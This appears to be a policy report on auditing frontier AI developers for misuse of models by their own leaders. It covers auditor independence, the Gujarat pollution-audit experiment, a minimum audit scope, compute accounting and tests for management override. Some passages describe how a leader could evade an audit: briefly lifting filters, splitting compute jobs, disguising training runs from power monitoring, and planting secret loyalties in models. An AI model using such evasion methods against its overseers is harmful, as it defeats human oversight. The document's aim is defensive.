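Before 2002, managers of American companies often chose the firm that audited their accounts. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act that year, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. Section 301 makes the board's audit committee directly responsible for appointing the auditor, setting its pay and overseeing its work at companies listed on a US exchange. The committee also settles disagreements between management and the auditor about financial reporting, and the auditor reports directly to it.

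Every committee member must be an independent director, who accepts no consulting or advisory fees from the company and is not affiliated with it. The committee can hire its own lawyers and other advisers. The company must pay these advisers and the auditor whatever the committee decides is appropriate, so a finance chief cannot punish an auditor for asking questions by cutting the budget.

Section 301 applies only to audits of a company's accounts. If a listed AI developer hires a firm to examine who has used its models, the chief executive can still choose the firm and sign the contract. An AI audit standard could use almost the same rule. A committee of independent directors would appoint, pay and dismiss the auditor, and no executive would negotiate the fee. The Accord's board committees could do this, although the Accord does not require it.

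Section 303 of the same Act bars officers and directors, and anyone acting under their direction, from fraudulently influencing, coercing, manipulating or misleading an auditor during an audit in order to make the accounts materially misleading. When the SEC adopted its detailed rule in 2003, it gave examples that included bribes, offers of future employment, threats to cancel a contract, blackmail, and attempts to have a partner removed from an audit for objecting to the company's accounting.

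A similar ban in AI auditing would cover both people in the invented case. The chief executive would break it by ordering a false log for the auditor, and the infrastructure lead by handing it over. An engineer who faces personal liability has a good reason to refuse. The existing law would probably not help, because a false record of model use would not necessarily make the accounts misleading. Developers could accept the ban as a term of the audit contract, but a contract can't impose the penalties of a statute.

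A third American rule makes dismissal harder to hide. A listed company must announce a change of auditor within four business days, state whether the auditor resigned or was dismissed, and describe any recent disagreements over the accounts. The company must also publish a letter in which the auditor states whether it agrees with this description. An AI standard could borrow this rule too, since a leader may hesitate to dismiss an auditor who can publicly dispute the reasons.

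### Boards that leaders control

A committee protects the auditor only if the leader cannot replace the committee. Under section 301, a director's independence depends on fees and affiliations, not on who elected the director. This is a serious weakness at companies where the founder holds most of the votes.

Mark Zuckerberg is chief executive and controlling shareholder of Meta. He owns nearly all of a class of shares with ten votes each, which gives him a majority of the votes and the power to elect every director. Exchange rules exempt such "controlled companies" from the requirement that most directors be independent. Audit committee members must still be independent, so Zuckerberg cannot sit on the committee, but he can decline to re-elect a member who has resisted him.

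Elon Musk has similar control over SpaceX, which took over xAI in February 2026. He leads the company and holds a majority of its votes through shares with extra voting rights. A company listed in the US must have an independent audit committee for its accounts, but a founder who keeps a majority of the votes still decides who is on the board.

If the chief executive in the invented case were a founder with these powers, the committee might hire a strict auditor and support it for a year. The founder could then vote in new directors at the next annual meeting, and the new committee could choose a more lenient firm, all without breaking any rule. At a listed company the vote would be public and investors might ask why the directors had left, so a board committee is still some deterrent even under a controlling founder.

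Sam Altman has no such block of votes at OpenAI, but the board's attempt to remove him still failed. On 17 November 2023, the directors of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed him as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned as chief executive within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board. He regained his board seat in March 2024, after an outside law firm concluded that his conduct had not required his removal.

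These events show that a board with full legal authority over a chief executive may be unable to use it when staff and investors side with the executive. Directors who remember such a defeat might be slow to back an auditor in a dispute with the same executive. None of this shows that Altman misused OpenAI's models.

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints these directors and can remove them. This added a layer of legal control, but when the new structure took effect, the two boards had almost the same members and Altman sat on both. One exception was the chair of the foundation's safety and security committee, who sat only on the foundation's board. Of the bodies OpenAI had then, this committee would have been the most suitable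 to appoint an auditor.

Anthropic has gone further in separating control of the board from its founders and investors. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, has now appointed a majority of the board, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026). These directors could serve on a committee that appoints the auditor, and the chief executive could not vote them out alone.

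Yoshino and Lemos point out that the trust's governing agreement is not public, that its trustees serve for only one year, and that shareholders keep little-understood powers to override its decisions. Without seeing the agreement, outsiders cannot easily judge how hard an override would be, or how much the votes of Anthropic's executives would count towards one. Because terms are so short, a trustee who defends an unpopular auditor may need reappointment within months.

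Yoshino and Lemos recommend that independent oversight bodies at AI companies have funding the company cannot withdraw, and members who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. Both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its content decisions, so they are recommending a model they work in. Their recommendations would still suit a committee that appoints an auditor, because with staggered terms a leader would need several years to replace all its members. The protection would be weak at Meta or SpaceX if the founder could use a majority of votes to change the members' terms.

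An internal audit department has the same difficulty. Its staff check the company's controls and report to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers they examine. But *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work on how hard it is to preserve real independence in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

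### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when a company no longer chooses its auditor comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in Gujarat, in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran the experiment with the state's pollution regulator and reported it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, the most polluting plants in Gujarat had needed a yearly environmental audit, and many of them hired and paid a private firm to do it. The scheme was strict on paper. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row and could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports.

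Plants in the study's control group paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer from this gap that auditors often did not take all the required measurements.

The sample contained all 473 plants in two industrial regions that were eligible for these private audits. The researchers randomly placed 233 of them in a treatment group and left 240 under the old system. They made four changes for the treatment group:

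1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditor from a central pool, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees that covered the cost of the work and left a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings. These back-checks were unannounced, and half took place within ten days of the auditor's visit.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500, so the average stayed at 45,000.

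Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of control plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with a second team's measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in their smoke, but the back-checks showed that 59 percent did. Auditors reported that 73 percent of plants were just under the limit, between 75 and 100 percent of it, but the back-checks found only 19 percent in that range. Across all pollutants, 29 percent of readings falsely showed that a plant complied.

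In the treatment group, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked in both groups reported more honestly at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them, so the improvement did not depend on attracting better auditors. But some dishonest reporting continued. Auditors placed 39 percent of treatment plants just under the particle limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

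Plants in the treatment group also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations in a separate survey about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction was in water pollutants, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. A few very dirty control plants account for part of the difference. Capping the highest 1 percent of readings cuts it to 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues give reasons to think those readings were genuine.

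The dirtiest plants made almost all the reductions, so the share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. This fits how the regulator punished violations. It seldom threatened to close a plant just over the limit or cut off its power, but it did so in more than 70 percent of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had lost their electricity or water at least once.

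Gujarat later adopted much of the reform. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, the regulator acted on the recommendations to allocate auditors at random and pay them a predetermined fee, in a revised scheme that dates from January 2015. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the new guidelines require a second check of auditors' work. Neither organisation is disinterested, since 3ie helped to fund the study and Duflo co-founded J-PAL, a research centre.

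### What the experiment leaves unknown

The researchers introduced random assignment, the central pool with its higher fee, and the back-checks together because the sample was too small to test each separately. The results therefore don't show how much each contributed, or whether random assignment alone would have had any effect.

The accuracy bonus began a year later, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the control group. This suggests that the bonus made reports more accurate, but its timing was not random, so another change at the start of the year could have contributed.

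Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee, accept a side payment from the plant and report whatever the plant wanted. Without random assignment, back-checks would be a weak incentive, because auditors known for leniency would still win clients. If the fee did not cover the cost of the work, even an assigned auditor would have a reason to skip measurements. An AI standard that borrowed only the random assignment would rely on a scheme that the experiment did not test. The experiment also did not test a levy, because the researchers raised the money for the pool themselves.

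The Gujarat setting also differs from AI auditing in what auditors could find out. Auditors in Gujarat could learn the truth by taking a measurement, but many had a financial reason not to take it or not to report it. The auditor in the invented case would have reported the unrecorded session but never learned of it. Independent appointment makes auditors more willing to report what they find, but it does little to help an auditor who looks in the wrong place or receives a false log.

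Back-checks are also harder to arrange. A factory chimney emits smoke every working day, so a second team can measure it ten days later, but an evening session on an unreleased model happens only once. A second audit team could search the same records and repeat the interviews, which might expose a careless or lenient first team, but it would have to rely on whatever traces the session left.

The effect on pollution may be the least transferable result, because it depended on a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. The Accord has no penalties, so an accurate report on a chief executive might have no consequences unless the board acted on it.

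The best length for each assignment is also unsettled. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than one year may be better where an auditor has to spend time learning a client's business, as in financial auditing. An auditor of a frontier AI developer would surely need that time, but long assignments weaken the protection that a lottery gives. Suppose that one of four qualified auditors would overlook a leader's misconduct. A chief executive who is free to choose could pick that auditor every year. If an administrator draws lots each year, the chance of drawing that auditor five times in a row is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1 percent. With a single draw for a five-year term, the chance of having that auditor for all five years is 25 percent. A term of two or three years would be a reasonable compromise.

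### Terms for the auditor's independence

An auditor the company did not choose may still own its shares or hope to work there. Brundage and colleagues propose independence terms, mostly borrowed from financial auditing, that become stricter at higher assurance levels (AALs). AAL-1 requires auditors to disclose conflicts of interest. AAL-2 adds cooling-off periods, income from a range of clients and disclosure of the terms of engagement. At AAL-3, the auditor's pay must come from a source other than the audited company.

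Lead auditors may not hold direct shares in the company they audit. Other team members may hold such shares if they disclose them. This exception makes it easier to hire experts on frontier AI, since many own shares in the developers, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell at short notice. Indirect holdings, such as shares held through an index fund, still need detailed rules.

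An audit aimed at leaders would be safer if the ban covered everyone who examines the leaders' own use of models. Proof that a chief executive had misused a model could sharply reduce the value of the company's shares, so a junior analyst with most of their savings in those shares would have a strong reason to accept an innocent explanation. The proposal does not include this stricter ban, which is an inference.

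Cooling-off periods would apply both to people who leave a developer to audit it and to auditors who leave to join a developer. For leadership misuse, the second group is the larger concern, because a senior executive can reward a lenient auditor with a job. One model is Sarbanes-Oxley, which bars a firm from auditing a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the previous year. An AI standard would need to cover many more jobs, since a research post at a frontier developer can be as attractive as an executive one.

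Limits on how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client are harder to apply to AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues report that other fields typically treat 10 or 15 percent of an audit firm's annual fees as the point at which one client threatens its independence. They suspect that AI auditing may need a higher threshold because there are so few frontier developers.

A specialist firm that audited only the six companies in the Accord, for equal fees, would earn 16.7 percent of its income from each. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to bring each one's share below 15 percent, and eleven to bring it below 10 percent. A firm could also take on other work. At the proposal's rough price of $1 million for an AAL-2 audit, it would need more than $9 million a year from elsewhere to bring that client's share below 10 percent.

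Raising the threshold would make the rule easier to meet but less useful. If one developer supplied 30 percent of an audit firm's income, the developer's chief executive could threaten the firm's survival without mentioning the findings. A central pool deals with this better, because no single developer could cut off the auditor's income, even if there were only a few developers.

The proposal does not specify who should run such a pool. It lists insurers, regulators, large business customers and industry levies as possible sources of money, but recommends none of them because there is little evidence on how well they work. It calls for urgent research and for progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

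Brundage and colleagues consider payment by insurers or regulators especially worth studying, since an insurer loses money if it misjudges a risk. Insurers are less promising as a source of payment for audits against misuse by company leaders. Liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing by the people they insure, so an insurer has little reason to pay for a search for harm it would not have to cover. A levy on developers is a better way to fund these audits, provided the developers do not run the fund themselves.

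### The small pool of experts

Strict independence rules may leave too few auditors. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full time on third-party safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20. If a standard excluded shareholders, recent employees of the developers, and firms that depended on one client, an administrator choosing auditors by lot might have very few candidates.

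The proposal partly answers this by holding the lead auditor to stricter rules than the rest of the team. A recent employee of a developer could join as a subcontractor with a narrow technical task, while someone without such ties led the audit. The lead auditor could then become a front for a subcontractor who does all the real work. Brundage and colleagues accept this risk, but think that requiring lead auditors to sign their findings, which has improved financial audits, would reduce it.

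An audit against leadership misuse may also need fewer AI specialists than other safety audits. Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models from audits of the systems and governance around them. Audits of access controls, logging and monitoring can draw on ordinary IT and security skills, and audits of decision rights and oversight can use established methods with few special tools. Most of the questions in the invented case are about these subjects: who could open the session, who approved it, and why there was no record.

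An experienced security or accounting firm could therefore lead such an audit and bring in model experts as needed. Large firms have conflicts of interest too, because many sell consulting to the companies they might audit, so the standard would have to restrict the other services an auditor can sell to the same client. Recruiting auditors more widely also does not help detect secret loyalties in models, which only a few specialists could hope to find.

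### When the government is also a threat

Letting a regulator appoint the auditor requires trusting the government, but a head of state could also attempt an AI-enabled coup. A government that wanted to use a developer's models against its opponents could appoint an auditor who would ignore it, or threaten an uncooperative chief executive with a hostile audit. If the chief executive and the government were working together, an auditor appointed by either would answer to someone with a reason to hide the misuse.

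One response is to divide the decisions so that no one official makes them all. A professional body could approve a list of qualified auditors, and an administrator could draw an auditor from it by public lot. The law could fix the audit fees and the levy in advance. The administrator could dismiss an auditor only for a stated cause, which the auditor could contest in court. Nobody has tried this combination, though the lot and the fixed fees come from Gujarat, and secure funding and removal only for cause resemble what Yoshino and Lemos recommend for oversight bodies.

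A government could still fill the list with friendly firms. Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-4 to require government involvement, but the several audit teams at that level may also have to represent more than one country. A simpler version would have two teams, one appointed by the board committee and the other drawn by lot from the regulator's list. Neither a founder who controlled the board nor a government that controlled the list could then choose both teams alone. If the leader and the government colluded, they could compromise both teams, which is a reason to add a foreign auditor where security rules allow it.

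Two full teams would cost more and compete for the same few specialists. The second team could instead repeat a random sample of the first team's work without notice, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

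## Fixing the audit's scope outside the company

An auditor the company did not choose can still miss leadership misuse by examining the wrong system. Suppose a developer sells one model to the public and keeps a stronger one for five executives. An auditor could test the public model for months, find that it refuses every dangerous request, and report this accurately. Readers of the report would learn nothing about the stronger model or how the executives use it.

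As in the invented audit, an auditor who agrees in advance to a narrow subject has no scope limitation to report. Financial auditing allows this too. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for audits of companies listed in the US, and its *AS 3105* lets an auditor report on a balance sheet alone, given full access to the information behind it. A standard against leadership misuse would therefore have to set the subject of the audit before management and the auditor discuss terms.

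### How accurate findings mislead

Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a company that rests on a partial or simplified view of it. Such errors can be innocent, because the most visible parts of a company are easier to audit than the riskiest ones. When leaders are the threat, someone may also have deliberately given the auditors a partial or simplified view.

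Portfolio blindness is the form that fits the case of the five executives. A frontier AI developer has many models: saved versions from different stages of training, research models, previews for partners, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. An auditor who examines only the best-known model may miss a riskier one elsewhere. The auditor in the invented case made this error because they saw only the main platform.

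Configuration drift occurs when the company changes the settings around a model after the auditor has tested it. The model may stay the same while staff relax a filter, connect a new tool, rewrite the system prompt or send some users to a different version. Brundage and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring because such changes can quickly make a finding out of date. A leader could also cause drift deliberately and briefly, for example by having engineers lift a filter on Friday evening and restore it by Saturday morning. An auditor who tested the system on Monday would see only the approved settings, and would need a history of the settings to find the change.

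An audit can also err by judging components only separately, because components that are safe alone can be unsafe in combination. Or it can err by judging the whole company by its public product, which may be well protected while the company's training systems and stored models are not. Leaders can work without going through the public product, so its usage limits and abuse monitoring do little to restrain them.

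### A minimum scope

The table lists seven items that management could not remove from an audit. The list as a whole is an inference from the routes to misuse, though several items also appear in published proposals.

| Item | What the auditor examines | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Every internally deployed model | All models that anyone in the company can use, released or not | Proposed by Brundage and colleagues |
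| Versions with safeguards removed | Where copies are, who can run them and who has done so | Brundage and colleagues want auditors to test such versions; the focus on their users is inferred |
| Executive and administrator accounts | Accounts that leaders, their assistants or system administrators can use, with all permissions | Gomez and colleagues include access controls on unreleased models; the focus on executives is inferred |
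| Emergency access | Every use of accounts that skip normal approval, for example during an outage | Borrowed from ordinary IT security |
| Exceptions granted to leaders | Every waiver of a rule, who asked for it and who approved it | Gomez and colleagues include override controls; the focus on leaders is inferred |
| Large compute jobs | Jobs above a set size, and jobs of any size that a leader ordered | The first part comes from Brundage and colleagues; the second is inferred |
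| Training data and model instructions | Who can change them, and what those people changed | Inferred from the risk of secret loyalties and rewritten system prompts |

The list covers assistants' accounts because a chief executive who knows that auditors will review executive accounts could use someone else's. It sets no minimum size for jobs that leaders order because retraining an existing model to favour one person may need far less computing power than building a new one. The scope should also cover the whole period since the last audit, so that management cannot limit the review to a week it has prepared for.

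Auditors would have to test each item in practice as well as read the policy on it. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, a credit-reporting company that had risk registers and incident-handling policies. It had not fixed known vulnerabilities, which attackers used in a large data breach in 2017.

Stix and colleagues recommend that companies write a system card, which describes a model's abilities, tests and safeguards, before they deploy the model internally. This would make the first item easier to audit, because an auditor could compare each internal model with its card and ask why any model had none.

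In the hypothetical case, the minimum scope would have included the research cluster, the model without refusals, the infrastructure lead's account and the order to keep no record. The auditor would have been entitled to ask about all four, but the entry would still have been missing.

### Who writes the scope and who can widen it

A board committee could set a minimum scope for the audit fastest, because it needs no new law. But at a company such as Meta, a founder who controls who sits on the board could wait for a new committee to narrow that scope. A standards body could write one minimum scope for the whole industry, though developers might dominate the body. A regulator could make the scope binding, but regulators often take years to update their rules, and a government might leave out its own dealings with a developer.

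The law could set the seven items in general terms, a standards body could define details such as the size at which a job counts as large, and the board committee could add items but never remove one. This division of work is an inference. It would suit the non-profit that Brundage and colleagues propose to oversee AI auditors. The non-profit's standards would need final government approval. Brundage and colleagues want many of its board members to come from outside the AI and auditing industries, and they suggest that several governments share the power to appoint and remove board members.

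A minimum scope cannot anticipate everything, so the auditor also needs the power to widen it. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to adjust the scope as they work, because some issues appear only during an audit. They also expect a contract to define the scope, and an ordinary contract needs both parties' consent to change. An AI standard could require a clause that works as follows:

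1. The auditor tells the board committee in writing what the audit will now include and why, for example because a log contains the name of an unknown model.
2. The company immediately preserves all related records.
3. The company gives access within a few days or states its objection.
4. An independent mediator rules quickly on any objection.

Only the last step comes from a published source, Brundage and colleagues, who propose rapid escalation and independent mediation for disputes about access. The duty to preserve records comes early because a leader could otherwise delete them during the dispute. The auditor should have to show how each addition to the scope relates to leadership misuse, so that the company doesn't face an endless search. The committee, or whoever else pays the auditor, should approve the cost of the extra work, since an executive could otherwise block it by refusing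 to fund it.

### Checking that the inventory is complete

An auditor cannot examine every internal model without knowing which models exist. The company would supply an inventory of its models and computing jobs, and a leader with a secret project would leave that project out. As with an access log, the auditor cannot find omissions by checking the listed entries.

The auditor can use ordinary completeness tests to check the inventory of models. One is to search the company's storage systems for large files that could contain model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and look for each one in the inventory. Another is to look in the inventory for the model names that appear in job schedules and error reports.

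To check a company's computing jobs, the auditor can use compute accounting, which tracks computing power to verify that the company used it as described. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes the basic calculation, in which the auditor adds up all declared and verified use and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If too little capacity is left over for a forbidden job, the company has shown that it did not run one on those chips.

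The capacity figure should come as far as possible from sources outside the company. An auditor can ask chip suppliers and cloud providers to confirm what the company bought or rented. Electricity bills show roughly how heavily the company used its chips.

Suppose a company has 10,000 chips. Each can run for 720 hours in a 30-day month, so the company's monthly capacity is 7.2 million chip-hours.

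| Use in the company's inventory | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Training the next model | 3,600,000 |
| Serving customers | 1,800,000 |
| Internal use and research | 900,000 |
| Idle time and repairs | 600,000 |
| Total declared | 6,900,000 |
| Capacity | 7,200,000 |
| Gap | 300,000 |

The gap is 4.2 percent of capacity. It would be enough to run 1,000 chips for twelve and a half days.

When the auditor asks about this, management says the chips were idle for longer than it first reported. The auditor can check that explanation against the electricity bill. Suppose a busy chip uses 1 kilowatt, including its share of the cooling, and an idle chip uses 0.3. If the chips were idle for the extra 300,000 hours, the site should have used 6.57 gigawatt-hours. If someone ran an undeclared job in those hours, the site should have used 6.78. The bill shows 6.78, so the auditor has good reason to doubt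 the explanation.

The result depends on how accurately the auditor knows each chip's power use, because the two totals differ by only 3.2 percent. If the auditor's estimate could be off by 5 percent in either direction, the auditor could not tell from the bill whether the job in the example had run, and an undeclared job of up to about 470,000 chip-hours could go unnoticed. With an error of 2 percent, the auditor would detect the job in the example but might miss one below about 190,000 chip-hours.

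Errors can be much larger when a company declares its use in calculations instead of chip-hours, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a company that declares a training run of 10^25 calculations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25. Repeated calculations could leave even an honest company with this gap, which is half as large as the declared run. A dishonest company could therefore hide a job of that size and blame the gap on repeated calculations, unless the auditor reran part of the work to check.

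A power meter outside the company's control could provide finer evidence than a monthly bill. Chips that train a model together alternate between calculation and communication about once a second, so their power use rises and falls. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a method for finding this rhythm in the power use of a whole site. When the operator did not try to hide training, the method detected at least 96 percent of runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. Against the most effective disguise tested, it detected at least 87 percent of runs over a day. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93 to 267 percent more computation for the same result.

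Kimpson and colleagues used simulated data, and other equipment with a similar rhythm can also trigger their detector. They tested whether it could tell if a site's main workload was training, and that workload accounted for nine-tenths of the peak power for AI. Smaller training jobs ran in the background even in the innocent cases. The results are therefore no evidence that a meter could reveal a small job that gives an existing model a secret loyalty.

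Compute accounting also would not reveal the evening session in the invented case. If the chief executive used eight chips for five hours, the session took 40 chip-hours, or 1/180,000 of the example company's monthly capacity, which is too little for any realistic measurement to detect. Compute accounting is useful for finding large hidden projects and undeclared clusters, but to find single sessions the auditor would have to check access records and ask staff.

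The calculation also works only if the auditor knows every place where the company's models run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the search for undeclared computing into two tasks: accounting for the use of known data centres, and making sure that no hidden ones exist. They write about states that use thousands of chips for months, and they acknowledge that many of the technologies involved have not yet been built or tested under pressure. A company may find it harder than a state to hide a data centre, because it has to buy or rent the chips. But a leader could copy a model to a friendly customer's computers, and the company's own figures would still add up. The auditor should therefore also trace copies of model weights that leave the company.

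### What happens when the company refuses

Suppose the auditor asks for the research cluster's records and the chief executive refuses. Financial auditors have a procedure for this, which IRBA's *International Standard on Auditing 705 (Revised)* sets out in the edition that South Africa's audit regulator publishes. Auditors elsewhere follow national versions, such as IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (2026), which applies to accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. The South African edition requires these steps:

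1. The auditor asks management to lift the restriction.
2. If management refuses, the auditor tells the people who oversee it, usually the board, and looks for another way to get the evidence.
3. If there is no other way, the auditor judges how much the missing evidence could matter. Where the possible effect is significant but limited, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, which is clean except for the named problem.
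4. Where the possible effect is both significant and widespread, the auditor withdraws. If that is not practicable, the auditor issues a disclaimer, a statement that they cannot give an opinion.

An auditor who disclaims an opinion on the accounts as a whole cannot give a clean opinion on one part of them in the same report. A similar rule for AI audits would stop a developer from advertising good results for its main platform when the auditor could not reach an overall conclusion.

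The PCAOB is stricter about restrictions that a client imposes. If they significantly limit the audit, the auditor should ordinarily issue a disclaimer of opinion. In a qualified opinion, the auditor may not just write "except for the limitation on scope", and must refer to what the missing evidence might have changed. If a company refused to provide its research cluster's records, an AI auditor could write that access controls worked except for any unauthorised use that those records might have revealed, so that readers understand what the company could be hiding.

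Withdrawal is less suitable for an audit of leaders, because a leader with something to hide would welcome it. An AI standard could require the auditor to stay and publish a disclaimer. If the auditor leaves anyway, the standard could require them to tell a regulator why, as some financial auditors already must.

Neither accounting standard allows an auditor to conclude from a refusal alone that the accounts are wrong. That conclusion, called an adverse opinion, requires evidence of a misstatement. Under the international standard, though, a restriction by management may affect the auditor's assessment of fraud risk.

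Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification, with arbitration for disputes. They cite both accounting standards as precedents. The standards support withholding a clean opinion and looking harder for fraud, but not a finding of misconduct based on the refusal. Nuclear non-proliferation is a closer precedent. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a party refuses to cooperate. They also mention the milder option of treating the refusal itself as a breach of procedure.

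The milder option seems better for leadership misuse. The auditor would report that the company had broken its duty to give access, and that the auditor therefore could not rule out misuse on the research cluster. The auditor would not accuse a chief executive of wrongdoing for protecting a real trade secret, but a chief executive who was hiding misuse could not get a clean report by refusing access. For this to deter anyone, the breach would need a consequence, such as losing a certificate that large customers or regulators require.

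### Trade secrets, legal privilege and classified work

Companies often have good reasons to limit access, since an auditor could leak a trade secret and may also work for other developers. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors work on the company's premises or on secured devices, under confidentiality agreements with penalties. A company could also restrict its most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, or divide it so that no auditor sees everything. Secure computing environments can let auditors run tests without seeing the model itself. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models outside normal operations.

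Some of these protections could help a leader track the auditor's work. If the company monitors the auditor's device, an executive might learn which logs the auditor has opened and whom to warn. Brundage and colleagues want testing environments that also prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. An audit of leaders would need the same protection for searches and interviews, perhaps with a third party, not the company, monitoring the device.

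Gomez and colleagues describe another way to protect secrets, in which only internal auditors see the most sensitive material and outsiders rely on checked answers. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report relied mainly on answers to detailed assumptions, and METR inspected little of the underlying evidence directly. This approach is weak against leadership misuse because the people who answer the questions work for the leaders. But an auditor checking who used a model and when does not usually need to know how the model works, so many of the relevant records contain few trade secrets.

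Legal privilege is harder, because it protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers. Financial auditors face a related problem when they ask a company's outside lawyers to confirm management's estimates of losses from lawsuits. According to UWorld, which prepares students for accounting exams, it is a scope limitation if a lawyer refuses to answer or management refuses to let the auditor ask.

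An AI standard could go further by separating records from legal advice. In the invented case, the chief executive mentioned a confidential legal matter, but the time of a session and the name of its user are not normally legal advice, so the minimum scope could require the company to always provide them. For session content, the company could give the auditor a list of what it was withholding and why, and an independent lawyer could check disputed items. American courts use similar lists in lawsuits, but their use in AI audits is an inference.

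Published proposals give much less guidance on classified work. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the highest assurance level may need security clearances. Governments grant these clearances, so a government could exclude an auditor it disliked. A leader might also move a private project onto a classified system to keep ordinary auditors away.

One partial remedy would be to include classified projects in the compute accounts without describing them. The government agency responsible for each project would confirm how many chip-hours it used, and auditors with clearances would check whether the company's leaders had used the systems for their own purposes. The lead auditor could then publish the share of computing power that auditors without clearances had not examined. This remedy is inferred, and it would fail if the agency and the leader were working together, but it would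 fit Brundage and colleagues' recommendation that audit reports describe every exclusion and the reason for it.

### Whether a fixed scope becomes a checklist

A fixed scope could encourage auditors to check the seven listed items and stop. Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards can turn into box-ticking that misses the real risks, and that people who know how they will be measured may aim for the measure instead of its purpose. A published scope would also help a leader plan around the audit. If auditors examined only jobs above 100,000 chip-hours, a careful leader would order several smaller jobs through someone else.

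But flexible standards let companies shop for a favourable opinion and let auditors cut corners, according to the same paper. Management's influence is the main problem in an audit of leaders, so the lack of a required minimum is the greater danger, as in the invented case.

The seven items can serve as a minimum if the auditor has the time and authority to go beyond them. An auditor paid only for the listed work will probably do nothing more, much as the underpaid auditors in Gujarat seem to have skipped measurements. The standard could reserve part of the budget, perhaps a fifth, for unannounced checks that the auditor chooses. It should also define the items by what people can do, for example "any model that a leader can reach", instead of naming models or systems, because management could take a named system out of the audit by renaming it.

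## Testing whether a bypass order is refused

An auditor who reviews every exception that leaders have granted will still miss orders that left no trace, and will learn little about how staff would respond to the next order. An audit standard could therefore combine a search of past records with staged orders. The auditor would search the records for signs that a leader had set a control aside, give employees a harmless bypass order to see whether they carried it out, and give a similar order to the company's AI model. Financial auditors already look for signs of management overriding controls in every audit. The proposal to stage orders to staff is inferred from research on obedience, while Forethought proposes tests of models that come close to a staged order.

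### Override tests in financial audits

Financial auditors must test for management override even when they have no reason to suspect it. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries adopt. For accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, its *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025) requires auditors to treat override as a fraud risk however trustworthy the managers seem, because managers can override controls in unpredictable ways. Managers can also alter records or present false information, so an auditor is more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees. PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the American standard for listed companies, requires similar tests.

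Under both standards, auditors test accounting estimates, unusual transactions and journal entries, which are lines in the company's books that record transactions or adjustments. Auditors ask the staff who process entries whether they have noticed anything odd, then select entries and trace them to supporting documents. The IAASB also requires evidence that the list of entries is complete. AS 2401 describes typical signs of a fraudulent entry, such as a rarely used account, a round number, a missing explanation or an author who doesn't normally make entries. Auditors concentrate on the end of the accounting period, when such entries are common.

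Estimates need a different method because nobody can check them when managers make them. The auditor compares them with the actual results a year later. For example, management might have expected customers to leave $2 million of bills unpaid when the true figure was $5 million. One error means little, because the managers did not have this year's facts. But if the errors in several estimates all made profits look higher, the auditor has to consider whether management is biasing the accounts.

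The auditor tries to establish the business purpose of any unusual transaction, such as a large sale that the company reverses shortly after the year ends. AS 2401 requires the auditor to read the documents and check whether the right people approved the deal under the company's own rules. Warning signs include needless complexity and a management team that cares more about how to account for the deal than about its purpose.

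Auditors must also make some of their work unpredictable, and they must not design tests that favour evidence for management's account. AS 2401 gives surprise cash counts and unannounced site visits as examples of suitable procedures.

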